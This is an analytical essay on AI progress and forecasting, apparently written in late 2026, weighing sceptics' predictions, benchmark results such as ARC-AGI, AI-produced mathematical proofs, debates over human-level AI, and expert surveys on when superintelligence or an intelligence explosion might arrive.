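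Linguists and psychologists have been right that language models learn from far more words than children do. Pinker calculated that a person would need about 15,000 years to hear the half a trillion words that ChatGPT's network had learned from, while children speak well after three years. Language models evidently do not learn as children do, but the singularity argument does not require them to, as long as developers can supply the data.

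### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus has made more precise predictions than most sceptics, and many of them held up. In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, he correctly predicted that it would still make things up, that its reasoning about the physical world and mathematics would remain unreliable, and that it would not be general intelligence. He also predicted that developers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other programs. But OpenAI offered a way to do this within months of the release, and AI agents that operate other software are now a large business.

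In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year several companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, that there would be no GPT-5 or only a disappointing one, and that nobody would have a robust way to stop models from inventing facts. This was accurate too, except that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, announced that December, did far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

His longer-range forecasts are in more trouble. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would not be able to do at least three of these five things by the end of 2029:

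1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not accept, but Marcus and Alexander agreed on similar bets for 2030. Aaronson remarked in 2022 that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. Three years before Marcus's deadline, AI can answer detailed questions about films and novels, and companies have published several of their new mathematical proofs in computer-checked form. AI often writes programs of more than 10,000 lines, but it can't reliably avoid bugs. Working as a cook looks like the hardest of the five tasks. Marcus could still win if judges apply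 the words "reliably" and "arbitrary" strictly, but he chose the list because he thought even three of the five were a long way off.

Marcus has fairly consistently been good at predicting which faults the next model would still have, but worse at judging which would last. His prediction that deep learning was about to hit a wall followed from these faults only if developers could not repair them. Developers repaired many of them by giving the models tools, more computation and training in reasoning.

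Marcus remains sceptical of the most extreme forecasts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already causing harm but calls the constant focus on the end of the world absurd and counterproductive. His claim is about what AI will do by 2030, and it is compatible with machines that surpass people at most intellectual work.

### Tests designed to expose weaknesses

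François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure the ability to learn a new skill from very few examples, which he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. GPT-3 solved none of them, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%. In December of that year o3 scored 87.5%, although it used an enormous amount of computation and had trained on some of the public puzzles.

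Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, on which the leading models scored in the low single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the aim and the method. People could complete the games, but the leading models scored below 1% when it came out.

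On tests of this kind, the first large gap between machines and people took five years to close, and the second took less than one. A low score on a new test is therefore poor evidence that a weakness will last, though it is good evidence that the weakness exists now. A sceptic can still point out that new tests keep revealing large gaps, which would be surprising if the machines were generally intelligent.

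### Proofs and new ideas in 2025 and 2026

The results hardest to reconcile with the sceptics' expectations are in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

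The agents' originality is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The evidence of originality is clearer for a second result, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

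These results refute the claim that language-model systems can only recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" also covers everything mathematicians do. They also show that Pinker's 2019 description does not fit present AI, because a long proof consists of stepwise, abstract reasoning. They do not show that AI is equally good at work that no computer can check.

Judging research is one example. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Coin tosses would do as well as the model about 4% of the time, so its advantage over chance is slight. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

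This failure matters for the singularity because choosing what to work on is the main part of AI research that people still do. Even models that can settle famous conjectures do no better than chance at this. The test is small, however, and it relies on the opinions of experts who often disagree with one another. A better test would be whether the proposed research works.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

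Some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In a *Nature* article of February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the cognitive scientist David Danks argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They wrote that general intelligence does not require perfection or expertise in everything, since no person has either, and that it does not require thinking the way humans do.

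Part of their evidence came from a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge held two five-minute written conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time. Passing for human for five minutes is an achievement, but it depends partly on acting, and a machine could manage it without being able to do a person's job.

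Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, including Marcus, reached a different conclusion in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They scored AI models on ten abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, with each ability worth 10%. A score of 100% would mean matching a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both got almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Melanie Mitchell also remained doubtful a month after the *Nature* article, because she did not think language models cope well enough with unfamiliar situations.

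The disagreement is mostly about whether great strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Chen and his colleagues allow this, as people do when they call a forgetful professor intelligent. Hendrycks and his colleagues cap the score for each ability at the human level, so GPT-5 gained nothing from knowing more than any adult. If human-level AI has to be at least as capable as an average person across intellectual tasks, systems still fall short when they cannot learn on the job as a person does. But a singularity could begin without human-level AI in that sense, since it needs only machines that are good enough at AI research.

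### Whether knowing about minds helps

Expertise on human minds does not settle whether a machine can have one. Cognitive scientists have disagreed about neural networks for 40 years, and psychologists helped to create the field. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples, without explicit rules. Two years later Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked the model, pointing out that for some unfamiliar verbs it produced forms no child would, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Marcus, who calls Pinker his mentor, continued the attack. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Rumelhart and whose first degree was in experimental psychology, now warns that superintelligence is coming soon.

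So the best-known sceptics represent one side of an old dispute within their field. Their side was right about the network of 1986 and may still be right about children. In 2022 Pinker himself separated the scientific question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of how to build better AI. He noted that aeroplanes surpass birds without working as birds do. Forecasts about superintelligence are mostly about engineering, where expertise in human thought is much less relevant than it is to the scientific question.

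Knowledge of people can even mislead those predicting what AI will do. A person who cannot say whether Mabel was alive at noon is seriously impaired and will not be able to write a program or a sonnet, but the same failure in a machine may be an isolated gap that the next version fills. Hofstadter's guess about chess relied on a similar inference, since people who play chess brilliantly can usually do many other things.

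Psychologists are more useful when they design tests, which help establish what a machine can do now, than when they forecast what its successors will do, which requires a judgement about trends. They have long studied animals and infants that seem to understand something but are really responding to a simpler cue, so they know how to rule out that explanation. The experiments on impossible languages are a good example of such testing, because they replaced an argument about what networks must be like with a measurement.

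Sceptics have also used psychology to explain why people believe in a singularity. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the columnist Michael Shermer wrote that he becomes suspicious of any prophet who expects the most important event in history to occur in his own lifetime. This is a reasonable warning about Kurzweil, but psychology can also explain the opposite error. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness", the tendency to expect accelerating growth to continue in a straight line. Because both sides can explain their opponents' beliefs this way, these explanations do not help anyone decide who is right.

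Experts in other subjects have not been reliable forecasters either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 27,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, and found in 2005 that they did no better in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders. AI specialists have had similar trouble with AI. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, they gave a median probability of 8.6% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which it did. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave 2.3%. The specialists' figure was about 3.7 times as high, so knowing about AI seems to have helped, but both groups thought a gold very unlikely.

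## Surveys and forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts show how long informed people think superintelligence is likely to take, but they cannot establish whether it is remote, because experts on minds and experts on machines have both predicted AI badly. The errors in past forecasts suggest how much to trust current ones.

### Dated predictions since 1965

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
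|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | Open |
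| Chalmers, 2010 | Would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100 | Open |

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his first forecast of human-level AI on hardware. He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations per second to match a brain. Supercomputers passed that figure years before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow, because nobody yet had the software. Allen and Greaves later argued against Kurzweil that faster hardware is not enough without the software.

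Famous predictions are not a fair sample, so in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they themselves die, and found no sign of it. This counts against Michael Shermer's explanation of why people believe in a singularity.

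The study is a good reason to ignore a date given without an argument, but it does not support a late date, because the people who expected a long wait had no better evidence than the optimists.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to many people. Müller and Bostrom ran one of the first in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, including the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 170 replied (31%). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only about 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Pinker's "Never, ever" was therefore an unusual answer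 even before the recent progress in AI.

The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the first in 2016, among people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions with recent authors from the same two conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) extended the sample to six publication venues. The last two columns of the table give the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

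| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have reacted to events more than they anticipated them.

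Most of the people contacted did not answer, and those who did may differ from the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about bias from differences such as seniority or region, but it cannot rule out that those who replied held different opinions from those who did not.

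### How the wording changes the date

The last two columns of the table should be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks in the 2023 survey, and more than a century later in the 2022 one. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, and both were about when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The gap may arise because the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a plumber at work and notice difficulties they don't think of when asked about "every task".

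Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers tended to imply later dates.

Analysts then have to combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and then aggregating the curves. Both involve judgement. For example, if three people put the chance of some event by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations in the 2023 data and took medians. On this analysis, the typical respondent gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date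 of 2047 or one several decades later.

A more recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about AI. The institute first reported that experts gave a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but its *Introducing LEAP* records that this wording was later corrected. The question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario was closest to what had happened. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%.

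A single year can also mislead. The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) refers to its authors' most likely year, which can be well before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and the next four years 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%. Scott Alexander's work on the scenario therefore doesn't mean that he expected superintelligence in 2027.

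### From human-level AI to superintelligence

None of the dates in the table is for superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. The AI Impacts questions concern machines that do every task better than human workers, which is more than human-level AI, but the machines need not be much better. The questions also cover physical work such as surgery, which an intelligence explosion might not need. In 2016, respondents even expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than "every task", although "every task" includes AI research.

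Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence existed and to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Among the most cited researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of becoming vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

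If, as these answers suggest, the first milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and superintelligence then has a 60% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of both by 2090 is roughly 30%. The full probability would be somewhat higher, because the first milestone could arrive earlier and leave more time for the second. The researchers surveyed in 2022 saw superintelligence this century as a serious possibility but did not assume it would happen. Most did not expect the very fast rise that Good described.

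The 2016 survey also asked about an intelligence explosion directly. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. They then rated the chance that this was broadly correct:

| Rating | Chance it stood for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
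| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of them therefore thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, though "unlikely" could mean a chance as high as 40%. If each respondent's estimate was the midpoint of the range they chose, the average chance was about 43%. Most did not rate the argument as likely to be right, but only about a quarter gave it a chance of 20% or less.

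Researchers still disagreed after AI had begun to do research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. They were divided on timelines and on whether an intelligence explosion would follow the automation of AI research, and those at universities were more sceptical. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This result does not indicate when general intelligence might arrive, since researchers could invent whatever else is necessary.

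### Whether cognitive scientists expect a longer wait

Nobody appears to have surveyed cognitive scientists on a similar scale. The nearest substitute is one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, the participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did theoretical rather than technical work, many were critical of claims about easy progress, and Hubert Dreyfus was a keynote speaker. Their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2048, compared with 2040 for a much more enthusiastic group, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

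Eight years is a small difference compared with the 69 years that a change of wording can produce. Only 43 people in the first group replied, and they had chosen to attend a conference about AI, so the result is weak evidence about cognitive scientists in general. But it suggests that the best-known sceptics may be more pessimistic than their colleagues. When Müller and Bostrom asked all their respondents which kinds of research would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science, the most common answer, and 40% chose artificial neural networks, which have since contributed far more than cognitive science.

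### How recent forecasts turned out

The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey was not published until September 2026, by which time some of its forecasts had already proved wrong. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the survey's answers, and those of other forecasters, with what happened. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026.

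Sceptics were not the only ones who failed to predict this breakthrough. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

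Todd found the same error in other forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

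These results are a good reason to move the survey dates earlier, but not to move all of them by 28 years. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment, so they did not underestimate everything. An 18-month record also cannot establish how well anyone predicts events decades away.

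*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. Its authors estimate that events have so far moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive 36 to 46 months after publication, between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. This calculation assumes that the pace holds to the end, even though the scenario's last steps depend on an intelligence explosion that has not yet begun.

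### Forecasts of November 2026

After METR's assessment of Anthropic's faster progress came out in November 2026, several forecasters revised or restated their views, though they were not all predicting the same event. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that "timelines" can refer to an AI that takes over AI research, to one that outdoes people at almost everything, or to the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

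| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
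| Ege Erdil | The same event as Kokotajlo's | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because of how fast AI has progressed in mathematics. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mostly want a method that makes training more efficient. He thinks a patient search through combinations of known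 ideas may find one.

The reply is plausible for small improvements. But testing a training method may take far more computing power than checking a proof, so a search that works in mathematics could be much slower in AI research. Patel's "superintelligence" is also weaker than Chalmers's, since it only has to equal the best expert in every field.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he describes superintelligence as much better than people at almost everything. He expects automation to increase both the amount and the quality of labour in AI research, according to the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks superintelligence is less likely than not to arrive within a year, even if developers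 don't slow down, though he wants them to.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the most sceptical of the group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says he disagrees with Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly about whether software alone could sustain an explosion, with computing power and real-world data roughly fixed. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that the feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude before fading. The estimates of r collected by Forethought and others support his caution, because most of their ranges include values too low for acceleration. If the loop fades early, progress has to wait for more chips and data, which fits a median of 2040.

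Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Still, he and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart and that a 20% chance is enough to require a plan.

### How likely a long wait still is

Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which implies a 50% chance that it takes more than 13 years. He doesn't give a probability that it takes until after 2050, but this must be below one half and is unlikely to be negligible. Patel's forecast implies a low probability of a wait that long. Christiano gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes more than a year, but doesn't say how much of that probability falls several decades away.

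Survey respondents gave a long wait a higher probability. In 2023, AI researchers as a group gave about a 50% chance that machines would still not outperform people at every task in 2047, and Adamczewski's analysis raises this to about 80%. Both figures are probably too high now, because the survey came before most of the progress described above and the same community was wrong by 28 years about mathematics. Superintelligence could also take longer than the milestones in the surveys. The most cited respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave only an even chance that superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence within 30 years.

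Informed forecasters therefore still disagree about whether a wait of several decades is a remote possibility or close to an even chance. Neither view supports Hanson's calculation of several centuries. Even the most distant median in the AI Impacts surveys, 2164 for the automation of every occupation, is within the time Chalmers allowed for human-level AI.
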